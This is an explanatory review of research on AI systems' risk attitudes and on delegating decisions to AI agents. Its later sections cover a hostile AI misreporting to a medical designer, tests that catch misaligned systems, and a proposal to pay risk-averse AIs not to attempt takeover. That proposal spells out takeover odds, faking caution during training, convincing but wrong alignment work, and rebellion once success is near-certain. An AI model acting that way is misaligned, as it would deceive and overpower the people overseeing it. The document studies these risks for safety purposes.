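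Individual models often don't fit this pattern. GPT-4o almost always called itself risk neutral but bet about a third of its money. Gemini 1.5 Pro always called itself risk averse but always rated its willingness to take risks at 7 out of 10. In the betting test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was much bolder than someone with square-root utility would be, but in the test with six options it was more cautious. A user who had seen only one of these tests would have misjudged how the model would behave in the other.

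Some of what looks like a risk attitude may come from the wording. The betting test doesn't make clear whether a winner also gets the original bet back. If not, each dollar bet loses 17.5 cents on average, and a risk-neutral player should bet nothing. The bets from o1-preview averaged $4.10, with a standard deviation of $4.85. The highest possible standard deviation for bets between $0 and $10 with that average is about $4.90, so the model must nearly always have bet close to everything or close to nothing. A risk-neutral model would produce the same pattern if it sometimes read the question one way and sometimes the other. Gemma 2 9B, which never bet anything, may have been very cautious or may have assumed that winners don't get their bet back.

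### Training for good behavior

Ouyang and colleagues noticed that models with better scores in a public safety ranking tended to be more cautious. The relationship was weak, accounting for only 8 or 9 percent of the variation in two of the tests. To find out whether ethical training causes caution, they fine-tuned five models, training them further on 178 questions, each with a good and a bad reply. The questions covered harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty.

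The effect was largest in Mistral 7B, a small model that had received little such training. The share of the time it gave the better reply rose from about half to almost always. Its average bet fell from $5.65 to $1.05, and when the stakes were 10 or 100 times higher, it bet nothing. Across the five models, the researchers estimate that a 10 percent increase in the ethics score reduces the appetite for risk by 2 to 8 percent, depending on the test.

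Instructions in the prompt didn't undo the change. When told to be risk loving, the original Mistral bet more than $8 on average. Given the same instruction, the version trained on all 178 questions still bet nothing, though it rated itself as more willing to take risks. A user who told this version their own risk attitude would have changed how it described itself but not how it bet.

Ethical training may not always make a model more cautious. A version of Mistral trained only on the helpfulness questions put more money into stocks than the original in the investment test, scoring 6.9 out of 10 compared with 5.8. The estimate of 2 to 8 percent also depends heavily on Mistral, because there were only five models, and GPT-4o, which already behaved well, hardly changed. Part of Mistral's apparent caution may also reflect a loss of ability, since its score on a test of recognizing sentiment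 fell from 70 to 17 percent after fine-tuning.

Ouyang and colleagues then had versions of Mistral read transcripts of companies' calls with investors and predict how each company's capital spending would change, on a scale from −1 (a substantial decrease) to 1 (a substantial increase). The original model's predictions averaged 0.124, and those of the version trained on all the questions averaged 0.001. The researchers take this as a sign that ethical training could lead to underinvestment. But a forecast of a company's spending is a belief, and a model can predict less spending without being averse to risk. An investor who relied on the trained model might invest too little because its forecasts were pessimistic, even if the investor made every decision personally. The versions trained on only one of the three qualities predicted actual spending better than the original did.

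The researchers tested models available in January 2025, including GPT-4o, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These are several generations behind the leading models of late 2026, so their individual scores are mainly of historical interest. A user of a newer model can't assume it has the same risk attitude as an older one with a similar name. Ouyang and colleagues found large differences within model families, and warn that an unannounced update could disrupt a strategy that a company had adjusted to the previous version.

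### Personas and partners

A few sentences of instruction can affect other models much more than they affected the fine-tuned Mistral. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) compared 764 people with agents based on Llama 3.3 70B, another fairly old model, in a foraging game with nine locations. The reward rises from one location to the next, but so does the chance that a predator will catch the player and cause a loss. Players learn the risks by experience.

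When given no description of its character, the model chose an average location of 4.3, while people chose 4.9. Its agents also varied only about half as much as people did. A model with a narrow range of attitudes can't match a varied group of users unless something adjusts it to each user.

The researchers then added short personas describing the agent's attitude to risk and whether it intended to seek or avoid risk, and these had large effects.

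| Persona | Average location | Caught by predator | Average reward per turn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk averse | 3.1 | 15% | 7.7 |
| Neutral | 4.5 | 27% | 12.1 |
| Risk seeking | 7.2 | 58% | 14.7 |

Okada and colleagues point out that this sensitivity is also dangerous because a small change in wording could accidentally make an agent take excessive risks. The boldest agents in this game earned the most on average, so a user who looked only at total rewards might not notice such a change until a run of bad luck.

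An agent's risk attitude can also shift when it works with others. In a second stage, the researchers put the agents in pairs, and the average of the two choices determined the result for both. Each agent moved toward its partner's level of risk, as people do, but the cautious agents moved further than the bold ones, whereas among people the bold ones moved further. A user who gives an agent a cautious persona may therefore get bolder decisions when that agent has to agree on them with someone else's agent.

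### When caution is a mistake

A system can look cautious because it doesn't understand the problem. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, tested four older models in an auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose an item is worth $30 to a bidder. Bidding $25 doesn't lower the price they pay if they win, because the second-highest bid sets it. It only makes them lose the item when the best rival bid is between $25 and $30. Bidding the full value is at least as good as bidding less, whatever the others bid, so even the most risk-averse bidder has no reason to bid less.

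All four models bid too little on average, by amounts ranging from $0.50 for Claude 3.5 Haiku to $5.30 for Gemma 3 27B, for items worth up to $49. A real dislike of risk can't explain these low bids. The researchers then replaced the sealed bid with a rising price, asking the model at each step only whether to stay in or drop out. The winner and the price are determined in the same way, but the simpler questions removed most of the underbidding. Gemma's average error fell to $0.30, and GPT-4o's fell from $3.30 to $0.50.

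Testing a model on problems where one act is best in every state can therefore help distinguish caution from confusion. If the model still picks the act that looks safe instead of the best one, its choices in harder problems may not reflect a risk attitude. Asking the model to explain its choices may be less useful. Zhu and colleagues had models write a short plan before each bid, and found that changing the instructions could improve the bids even when the plans showed no better understanding.

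### Showing and telling

Even a system that can adopt any risk attitude has to learn its user's. The user can describe it in words or let the system infer it from past choices. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the two methods in an experiment with 267 American adults.

The participants first made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries. They then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them in similar problems. Finally, they made 13 new choices, which the researchers used as the correct answers. One agent received a participant's first 13 choices and another received only the written instructions. Both used Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time. Any decision by an agent or a participant could determine a cash bonus, so participants had a reason to choose honestly and write clearly.

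The agent given past choices matched 74 percent of the new ones, compared with 71 percent for the agent given instructions. The difference is statistically reliable but small, about 0.4 of a choice out of 13. Results with GPT-5.4 were similar.

Both figures look less impressive given that an agent with no information about the participant matched 65 percent. That agent is the closest thing in the comparison to a fixed rule, since it had nothing to adapt to. Seeing the choices added 9 points to its score, and reading the instructions added 6. A standard expected utility model fitted to each participant's first 13 choices matched 75 percent, so the AI agent that saw the choices predicted about as well as the model did. No method is likely to get close to 100 percent, because people don't always choose the same way when they face a similar problem twice.

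An agent that saw two well-chosen past choices did as well as one given the written instructions. The more useful choices were between lotteries with similar average payoffs, or came from problems like Allais's. An agent that saw two easy choices, where one lottery was better whatever happened or had a much higher average payoff, matched only 68 percent. Almost everybody makes the same easy choices, so an agent can learn little from them about anyone's attitude to risk.

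The instructions fell short mainly because people found them hard to write. When Claude wrote instructions based on a participant's first 13 choices, an agent that read them matched 73 percent of that person's choices. Claude's instructions averaged about 1,500 characters, compared with about 240 for people's. People used words such as "highest" and "chance" more often, while Claude wrote more often about expected value.

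Instructions worked worst for participants who made Allais's pattern of choices most often. The two methods were about equally good for participants who never made it, but the agent that saw past choices was ahead by about 7 points for those who made it at every opportunity. Ellis and Huang suggest that such people have more to explain. Someone who follows expected utility theory only has to convey how much they value each amount of money. Someone like Kate, who squared the chance of a better result, also has to convey how they treat probabilities, which few people could put into words even though their choices reflect it.

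A user can give an agent both kinds of information, but the agent then has to decide what to do when they point to different choices, as they did in about a quarter of cases. When given both, Claude followed the written instructions in 67 percent of these cases and GPT-5.4 followed them in 49 percent. Two users who supplied the same information could therefore get different decisions if they used different companies' models.

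The participants were also poor judges of which method suited them. Past choices worked better for 46 percent, instructions worked better for 28 percent, and the two worked equally well for the rest. Among participants for whom the method made a difference, 56 percent picked the better agent when asked which should choose for them, which is not reliably more than the 50 percent expected from guessing. Most of them picked the agent they believed would do at least as well as the other, so their errors came from mistaken beliefs rather than carelessness.

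A match rate counts every disagreement equally. A participant loses very little if the agent picks a lottery they like only slightly less, but may lose a lot if the agent misjudges a choice with a large downside. The agent with the higher match rate is therefore not always better for the user.

### Asking people about risk

Two years earlier, Clatterbuck and colleagues were much less hopeful about learning users' risk attitudes from choices between lotteries. They reviewed research on how people respond to questions about risk and concluded that developers should not rely on hypothetical choices. Holt and Laury, for example, found that people grew more cautious at higher stakes only when the money was real. Different methods also give different answers about which of two people is more cautious, which is a serious problem for a system that has to tell its users apart.

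A much simpler question did better. In a survey of about 22,000 Germans, Thomas Dohmen and colleagues asked how willing people were to take risks in general, on a scale from 0 to 10. The answers predicted how people behaved in experiments with real money. People's ratings of their willingness to take risks in separate areas, such as driving, health and finance, correlated at about 0.5. A general attitude seems to account for roughly 60 percent of the variation in these ratings, but a good deal still depends on the area.

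These findings conflict less with those of Ellis and Huang than they first appear to. The choices in the later experiment could affect a real payment, and the agent only had to predict more choices of the same kind. Nobody tested whether the lottery choices could predict how early a participant leaves for the airport. People who write poor free-form instructions may still give useful ratings on a scale. Overall, the evidence favors learning from real choices in the area where the agent will work, and using a general rating when there are none.

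An AI travel agent could learn about a traveler's attitude to risk by asking them to choose between two itineraries. In an example from Clatterbuck and colleagues, one itinerary has a 40 percent chance of taking 14 hours and a 60 percent chance of taking 16. The other has a 40 percent chance of taking 8 hours and a 60 percent chance of taking 20. Both take 15.2 hours on average, so a traveler who prefers the first is cautious about travel time. By varying the figures, the agent could find out how much extra time the traveler would accept to avoid the risk.

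Watching what users do avoids the problem of imaginary stakes, but a system can read too much into their behavior. It may infer that a traveler rejected a cheaper flight that the traveler never saw. People are also inconsistent across settings. The same person may buy insurance, which suggests a dislike of risk, and lottery tickets, which suggest a taste for it.

Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore propose starting with broad categories. If a user rates their willingness to take risks at 0 or 1, the assistant would plan for them to reach the airport six hours before an international flight. It would allow three hours for a rating of 4 to 6, and one hour for a 9 or 10. The assistant would then adjust to what the user does and says about travel, but wouldn't apply what it learns to their investments or health. The researchers call for more study of how well this works.

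### Whose attitude an agent should follow

Knowing a user's risk attitude doesn't settle whether the agent should copy it. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two models. In the proxy model, the agent represents the user and decides as the user would. In the off-the-shelf tool model, developers offer a range of agents with fixed or tightly limited attitudes, and the user picks one, much as a saver picks a pension fund.

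The proxy model fits an assistant that writes emails or arranges meetings in the user's name, because other people will treat its decisions as the user's own. It also suits people who may mind the risk itself even when the result is good, like the cautious saver whose adviser made a risky bet. A faithful proxy makes responsibility clearer too, since users can more easily accept the consequences of decisions they would have made themselves.

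The case for the tool model starts from the concern that people's own risk attitudes may serve them badly. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite figures from the investment company Charles Schwab for three hypothetical portfolios between 1970 and 2014. With 30 percent in stocks, $10,000 grew to about $390,000, and the largest loss was 14 percent. With 80 percent in stocks, it grew to about $892,000, but the largest loss was 44 percent. A saver can use these figures to make an informed choice without answering questions about lotteries. The experts who chose the portfolios also left out extreme options, such as putting everything into stocks.

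Human professionals often work this way. A doctor doesn't have to order every test that an anxious patient wants, and a financial adviser can decline to put a client's savings into cryptocurrency. The tool model also lets a developer refuse to supply agents with reckless attitudes. Refusing protects other people, who never agreed to the user's risks, and the developer, who may be held responsible for any harm.

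Clatterbuck and colleagues lean toward the tool model, partly for these reasons and partly because they doubt that developers can measure individual attitudes accurately. Ellis and Huang's results weaken the second reason, at least for choices between lotteries, because an agent given two past choices did better than one given no information. But their results also raise a problem for the tool model, which relies on users to pick the right agent. Participants did little better than chance when they picked between two agents. They had no record of either agent's performance, so clear track records might lead to better choices.

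A menu also leaves many users with an imperfect match. Suppose a user breaks even at a 20 percent chance of failure, and the closest agents available break even at 10 and 30 percent. If the chances of failure are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, either agent will disagree with the user in one decision out of ten. These are close calls for the user, so either agent still provides three quarters of the benefit that a perfect match would, compared with never acting.

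Clatterbuck and colleagues list several intermediate arrangements that developers could use, such as an agent that follows the user's attitude within limits, or one that starts from a default and adjusts part of the way. The limits could depend on the task, so that an agent follows the user freely when it books restaurants but is more cautious with large sums of money. Buchak has argued that someone who must choose for a person whose attitude is unknown should adopt the most cautious reasonable attitude. An agent could start there with a new user, although this would serve a bold user less well until the agent learned more.

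## Deciding whether to delegate when the match is imperfect

Few principals will find an agent with exactly their own break-even probability, so they need to know how large a difference they can accept. Suppose a principal can't judge risks herself, and must either let an agent make every decision in a series or never act. Each time, acting gains her *G* if it succeeds and loses her *L* if it fails, and she breaks even when the chance of failure is *p*. The agent always knows the chance of failure and acts whenever it is below *q*.

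When the chance of failure is *x*, acting is worth (*G* + *L*)(*p* − *x*) to her. If every chance from 0 to 100 percent is equally common, adding this up over the decisions in which the agent acts gives

average gain from delegating = (*G* + *L*) × *q*(2*p* − *q*)/2.

For a principal who would otherwise never act, the gain from delegating is largest when *q* equals *p* and stays positive as long as *q* is less than twice *p*. An agent who is too cautious therefore still helps her, but one who is too bold helps only below that limit. The doctor, who breaks even at 60 percent, is exactly at the limit for a patient who breaks even at 30 percent. The contractor, who breaks even at 83 percent, is far above it for the shop owner, who breaks even at 9 percent. If the principal would otherwise always act, any agent who is too bold still helps her, and only one who is much too cautious can leave her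 worse off.

### Accuracy, alignment and reach

In that calculation, the agent knows the odds and the principal knows how bold the agent is, but often neither is true. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, by Daniel Herrmann and colleagues, offers a framework for a principal who is unsure about both. She weighs how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match hers, and its reach, meaning the problems it can take on and the acts available to it.

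A principal who wants to delegate every possible decision can accept almost no mismatch. If she and the agent have the same values, she needs total trust in its beliefs. If their values may differ, there can't be even one situation in which the agent would choose act *b* while she, knowing everything the agent believes and wants, would choose act *a*. If there were, she could face a choice between two packages that differ only in that situation, where one gives *a* and the other gives *b*. The agent would pick the package with *b*, and she would lose by delegating, with no gain in other situations to offset the loss.

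The proof depends on the artificial packages. An agent that only books flights will never face them, and a principal who delegates one kind of decision can accept some bad choices from the agent if the good ones outweigh them. For example, if few drugs have between a 40 and a 70 percent chance of a cure, the range where the patient and the doctor disagree, the doctor's knowledge may help the patient more than the disagreements hurt.

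### Keeping score

To compare an agent with a principal before anyone knows which decisions will come up, Herrmann and colleagues consider gambles that the decision maker can accept or refuse. Refusing always pays zero. They judge each choice with hindsight, average over the gambles that might arise, and define three quantities:

loss = losses on accepted gambles + winnings missed on refused gambles

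gain = winnings on accepted gambles

net score = loss − gain.

When the principal and agent would face the same gambles, the principal should delegate if the agent's loss is no higher than hers. When they would face different gambles, she should compare their net scores, where a lower score is better.

The first rule is sound for a risk-neutral principal. The winnings on offer are the same whoever decides, and the loss equals those winnings minus the expected payoff, so a lower loss always means a higher expected payoff. The second rule is less reliable because the net score equals the missed winnings minus the expected payoff, which penalizes a missed opportunity twice. For example, suppose a gamble has an even chance of winning $60 or losing $100. Accepting it has a loss of 50 and a gain of 30, for a net score of 20, while refusing it has a loss of 30 and no gain, for a net score of 30.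 Lower scores are better, so the rule favors accepting, although accepting loses $20 on average.

In two of their worked examples, Herrmann and colleagues also count an avoided loss as a gain. This departs from their formula but happens to correct it when both parties face the same gambles, because the net score then falls by exactly $2 for each extra dollar of expected payoff. A principal who cares about average payoff can skip the score and compare expected payoffs.

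### An adviser who peeks

In the first example, Alice can open a box that holds −$5, $3 or $8 with equal probability, or leave it shut and get nothing. The average is $2, so on her own she always opens it. Bob can first look into a different box and learn one amount that hers doesn't contain. But he also has a bias, which makes him value opening Alice's box at either $4 more or $3 less than she does, with equal probability, and she doesn't know which.

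The bias can change Bob's choices because it applies only when he opens the box. Even so, he and Alice agree under full information. Whichever bias he has, he would refuse a box he knew held −$5 and open one he knew held $8. He would also open one he knew held $3, unless he had the negative bias, which would leave him indifferent.

The table gives the results, with avoided losses counted as gains.

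| Who decides | Average payoff | Net score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alice | $2.00 | −2.00 |
| Bob, if he overvalues opening | $2.00 | −2.00 |
| Bob, if he undervalues opening | $1.83 | −1.67 |
| Bob, bias unknown | $1.92 | −1.83 |
| Bob, if he had no bias | $2.33 | −2.67 |

If Bob overvalues opening, he opens every box regardless of what he has seen. If he undervalues it, he opens only when he has found the −$5 elsewhere. His information would be worth 33 cents a box to Alice, but the bias costs her 42 cents, so she should decide for herself.

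Herrmann and colleagues reach the same conclusion, but an arithmetic error makes their margin too wide. They put Bob's gains at 32/12 and his net score at about −1.83. The outcomes in their table add up to gains of 43/12, which makes the score about −0.92. Alice is right not to delegate, but by only 8 cents a box.

### An adviser who isn't worth the fee

In a second example, delegation goes wrong more seriously. Alice's box now holds −$400, $25, $100 or $225 with equal probability. The average is −$12.50 and she is risk neutral, so on her own she never opens it. Bob again looks into another box first, and he charges $50. His utility is the square root of the amount gained, or minus the square root of the amount lost, so the four amounts are worth −20, 5, 10 and 15 to him.

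This utility function shrinks large losses as much as large gains, although Herrmann and colleagues call it risk averse and write that it amplifies losses. A loss of $400 is 16 times a loss of $25, but Bob minds it only four times as much. He would open the box without looking anywhere, since his expected utility is 2.5, while Alice would refuse the same gamble.

Bob opens the box if he has found the −$400 or the $25 elsewhere. If he has found the $100, he is indifferent, and in the example he leaves the box shut. His choices bring Alice a total of $275 over the twelve equally likely cases, or $22.92 on average. After the $50 fee, she is on average $27.08 worse off than if she had left the box alone. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that she should delegate, but they base this on a score, −700/12 against her −150/12, that leaves out the fee. An appendix to the longer version charges the fee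 only when Bob opens the box, and also concludes that she should delegate. On those terms, Alice would still lose $2.08 on average.

They also suggest that Bob's attitude to risk protects Alice from the −$400, but it is his information that protects her. If Bob shared her utility function, he would open the box only after finding the −$400 elsewhere, and would be worth $29.17 to her. The actual Bob also opens it after finding the $25, when the remaining amounts average −$25, which lowers his value to her by $6.25. In both cases he is worth less than $50 to her. The 2026 conference version repeats the gains of 32/12 and the score of −700/12 without correction.

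These errors don't affect the theorem about delegating every decision or the general point that good information can outweigh a mismatch. If Bob charged $20, Alice should hire him, despite his attitude to large losses.

### When the agent can do more

An agent can also be useful because it has access to better opportunities. In a third example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and both care only about the average payoff. Alice will face one of three boxes at random, with averages of $2, zero, and −$1.67, and she would refuse the last. Bob will face one of five at random, the same three plus two that average $2.50 and $5. Alice can expect $0.67 if she decides for herself and $1.90 if she lets Bob decide.

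Herrmann and colleagues point out that Alice would therefore delegate even if Bob kept a small fee. Bob's advantage is 1.46 by net score but only $1.23 in money, so a $1.40 fee would look acceptable by the score but leave her poorer.

If Bob has enough reach that his worst option is better for Alice than her own best option, she gains by delegating to him even if he tries to hurt her. But more reach can also give an agent worse options. An AI system might be able to manipulate people, or get into high-stakes automated negotiations that its user would never have entered. Agents who choose alike at one level of stakes can differ at another, so an agent whose attitude to risk suits its user when it books restaurants may suit that user badly once it can sign contracts.

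Alice could try to learn from experience whether to delegate. Herrmann and colleagues propose a repeated experiment in which she sometimes decides and sometimes lets Bob decide, gradually favoring whichever has paid better. In their simulations, a standard learning method settled on the better choice when the boxes' contents didn't vary much. Otherwise, learning can take a very long time. In the first example, she would need more than 25,000 boxes under each arrangement to clearly distinguish an 8-cent difference from luck. Trial and error is also a poor way to discover that an agent accepts rare disasters, and Herrmann and colleagues recommend it only for low-stakes decisions.

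### How much to tell an AI that might be hostile

Bob's mismatch with Alice is mild, and she knows roughly what it is. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies a harsher case, in which a designer doesn't know whether an AI system wants to help or to do as much damage as it can. The designer keeps the final decision and controls only how much information the system gets.

In the model, the designer decides which patients receive a risky treatment. Treating someone who needs it scores 1, treating someone who doesn't scores −1, and leaving a patient untreated scores 0. The designer shows the system some attribute of the patients, such as their diet, and the system reports how that attribute relates to the need for treatment. The designer then treats every group in which the system reports that at least half the patients need it. The designer knows from past data what share of all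 patients need treatment, so a system that lies must report figures consistent with that share.

Suppose 40 percent of patients need treatment, and the system sees an attribute that 40 percent of patients have. In both the best and worst cases, these are exactly the patients who need treatment. In the best case, the system reports this, and the designer scores 0.4. In the worst case, the system reports that none of them need treatment and that two thirds of the other patients do. This report matches the past data, because two thirds of 60 percent is 40 percent. The designer then treats the other 60 percent, none of whom need it, and scores −0.6.

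An attribute that picks out just under 20 percent of patients limits the harm a hostile system can do. The system can still get that group treated unnecessarily, but it can't get everyone else treated, because at least half of them would have to need treatment, and that would be more than 40 percent of all patients. The best choice depends on how much weight the designer puts on the worst case. Fudenberg and Liang suggest interpreting this weight as the probability that the system is misaligned.

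| Attribute the system sees | Best case | Worst case | Best choice if the weight on the worst case is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One that 40% of patients have | 0.4 | −0.6 | Below 1/3 |
| One that just under 20% have | 0.2 | −0.2 | Between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| None | 0 | 0 | Above 1/2 |

The middle option exists only when between a third and two thirds of patients need treatment. Outside that range, a hostile system has less room to lie, and the designer should give the system full information if the weight is below one half and none if it is above. With several groups of patients, a designer who grows more worried should restrict the system first in the groups where past data already give a fairly clear answer, for example in a group where 65 percent need treatment before one where 52 percent do.

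Fudenberg and Liang also let the designer limit how strongly an attribute can predict the need for treatment. If no more than a third of patients need it, a moderately worried designer should look for attributes that identify a few patients who certainly need treatment and leave the rest in one group. The system can then provide decisive evidence that someone should be treated, but not that someone shouldn't be.

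*Friend or Foe* models a single decision with a system that is either perfectly aligned or perfectly hostile, and leaves partial alignment to future work. An agent that agrees with its principal under full information is usually somewhere in between. If such an agent is honest, the principal can avoid the problem of different risk attitudes by asking it for a forecast instead of a decision and then applying her own risk attitude. But the agent may have a reason to distort the forecast. If a doctor wants to try a drug with a 50 percent chance of a cure and the patient insists on at least 70 percent, the doctor could get his way by reporting 75 percent.

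Testing is an alternative to withholding information. Fudenberg and Liang describe a 2024 model by Chen and colleagues in which the principal gives an AI system many tasks without revealing which are real and which are tests. If the system has imperfect memory and the principal can run enough tests, she gets the best possible result, because misaligned systems either reveal their misalignment or behave well to avoid detection. This works on a system that would misbehave if it thought nobody was watching, but it would reveal a different attitude to risk only if the tests included choices with uncertain results.

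### Making an AI more cautious than its principal

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a report from the research organization Forethought, argues that AI companies should deliberately create a difference in risk attitude, which we have so far treated as a defect. It recommends that they consider training AI systems to be risk averse about resources such as money and computing power, as a second line of defense in case a system has goals that its developers didn't intend.

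Suppose such a system wants to make as many paperclips as possible, and puts its chance of taking over the world at 50 percent. If it gets nothing for staying obedient, it has no reason not to try. A company could pay it to cooperate and let it spend the money as it likes, within limits. But if the system is risk neutral about resources, the company would have to offer it more than half of all resources. A sufficiently risk-averse system would accept very little.

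Forethought recommends the utility function

*u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)*,

where *w* is the system's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future pay. This is the exponential utility of the earlier examples, with a risk tolerance of 1/*α*. If *α* is 0.01, the risk tolerance is $100, and the system values a coin toss for $100 or nothing at about $38. It would take $40 instead.

Utility can never rise above 1 on this scale, so taking over the world is worth at most 1, however much the system would gain. Suppose a failed takeover leaves it with nothing, it puts its chance of success at *s*, and it puts the chance that the company will keep a promise to pay *x* dollars at *t*. It cooperates if *t*(1 − *e*^(−*αx*)) is greater than *s*, which means that

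*x* > −(1/*α*) × ln(1 − *s*/*t*).

If *s* is 50 percent and *t* is 51 percent, the company has to offer about $394. If the system earns 10 percent a year on its money, that equals a wage of about 10 cents a day. If the system is 90 percent sure of being paid, $82 is enough. No offer works if the system thinks a takeover is more likely to succeed than the company is to pay.

Forethought prefers exponential utility to other kinds of risk aversion partly because the system then makes the same choices however much money it has. Trainers can therefore tell which choice to reward without knowing how much money the system thinks it has. Many copies of the system also have no reason to agree to gamble together, because under exponential utility, unlike the alternatives, repeating a gamble doesn't make it more acceptable.

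The exact degree of caution matters less than one might expect. With *α* at 0.000001, the system is almost risk neutral about sums around $1,000, and the necessary offer rises to about $3.94 million, which a company might still find worthwhile for a very capable system. Too much caution causes a different problem, because a system with *α* at 0.1 would rather steal $10 with a 99 percent chance of success than cooperate for a 51 percent chance of $394.

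### Would it still be useful?

Critics of the proposal object that ambitious work, such as running a company with trillions of dollars or trying to negotiate a slowdown in AI development, requires taking some risk. Forethought replies that the system would be cautious only about its own resources, and that the right pay can make it treat its employer's money differently, as bonuses do for hedge fund traders.

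Ross's condition shows how this could work. Suppose the employer is risk neutral, the system has exponential utility, and a project will earn the employer between nothing and $1 million. If she pays the system −100 × ln(1 − *w*/2,000,000) dollars when the project earns *w*, it gets $28.77 for earnings of $500,000 and $69.31 for earnings of $1 million. Like her, it is then indifferent between the project earning $500,000 for certain and a coin toss between $1 million and nothing. Because its utility is exponential, the same schedule works however much money it already has.

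Stretching the payment schedule over larger sums weakens the incentive, because the system's utility has an upper limit. If the project could earn up to $1 trillion and the top payment stayed at $69.31, an extra $1 million for the employer would at first bring the system about 0.005 cents. A system that maximized expected utility exactly would still respond to that, but a real one might not, so the critics' worry is stronger for the largest projects.

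They also doubt that payment can buy good work that nobody can check, such as research on how to align more powerful systems. If the company pays for whatever looks convincing, the system has a reason to produce work that looks convincing even when it is wrong. Forethought suggests paying part of the reward later, once people can judge the work. With a delay of five years, the $394 becomes about $633. The delayed payment gives the system a reason to give good advice, but only if it expects that people will still be around, will be able to judge the advice, and will keep their word.

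Some instructions would still cause problems. A very cautious system that cares about human welfare might refuse an action that would almost certainly help people enormously if it slightly raised the risk of a catastrophe. Forethought accepts this and advises against combining its utility function with the goal of maximizing welfare. It expects less trouble from systems that aim to follow instructions within fixed rules, which is closer to what AI companies now try to build.

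### Would the caution last?

Trainers can offer a system small gambles but not a real chance to take over the world, so they have to hope that what it learns from the gambles carries over. A system that already had other plans might also pretend to be cautious until its training was over.

Forethought is cautiously optimistic, arguing that the desired behavior is simple and easy to reward correctly, and that a wide range of attitudes would suffice. Trainers could reward a system for choosing between real lotteries according to the utility function, and let it spend the winnings. They could then train it on prizes below $1,000 and test it on prizes of up to $100,000. In early experiments with language models, caution learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to questions about enormous stakes.

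That is encouraging, but answering a question about an enormous gamble is very different from being able to take one. Other evidence is less favorable, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet's attitude to risk differed even between two of Ouyang and colleagues' small-stakes tests. Mild caution is also hard to detect at low stakes, because a system with an *α* of 0.000001 would make almost the same choices in training as a risk-neutral one.

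Another objection is that caution only delays a takeover until the system is strong enough to be nearly certain of success. This is true under the formula, where a system sure of receiving $800 would cooperate until it put its chance of success above 99.97 percent, and would then rebel. Forethought concedes that its proposal won't restrain extremely powerful systems. It hopes that weaker ones will come first, and that companies can pay them to reveal their real goals, expose security flaws and help align their successors.

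Some critics think a failed takeover would be more useful than a deal, because it would persuade governments and the public that the danger is real. On this view, it could be better to leave early systems risk neutral, so that they reveal themselves while they are still weak. Defenders of the proposal answer that a risk-neutral system will attempt a takeover only if it has a real chance of winning, and that the attempts closest to success would be the most convincing. They would rather offer a suspect system $100 to give to a named charity and see whether it spends the money on something else.
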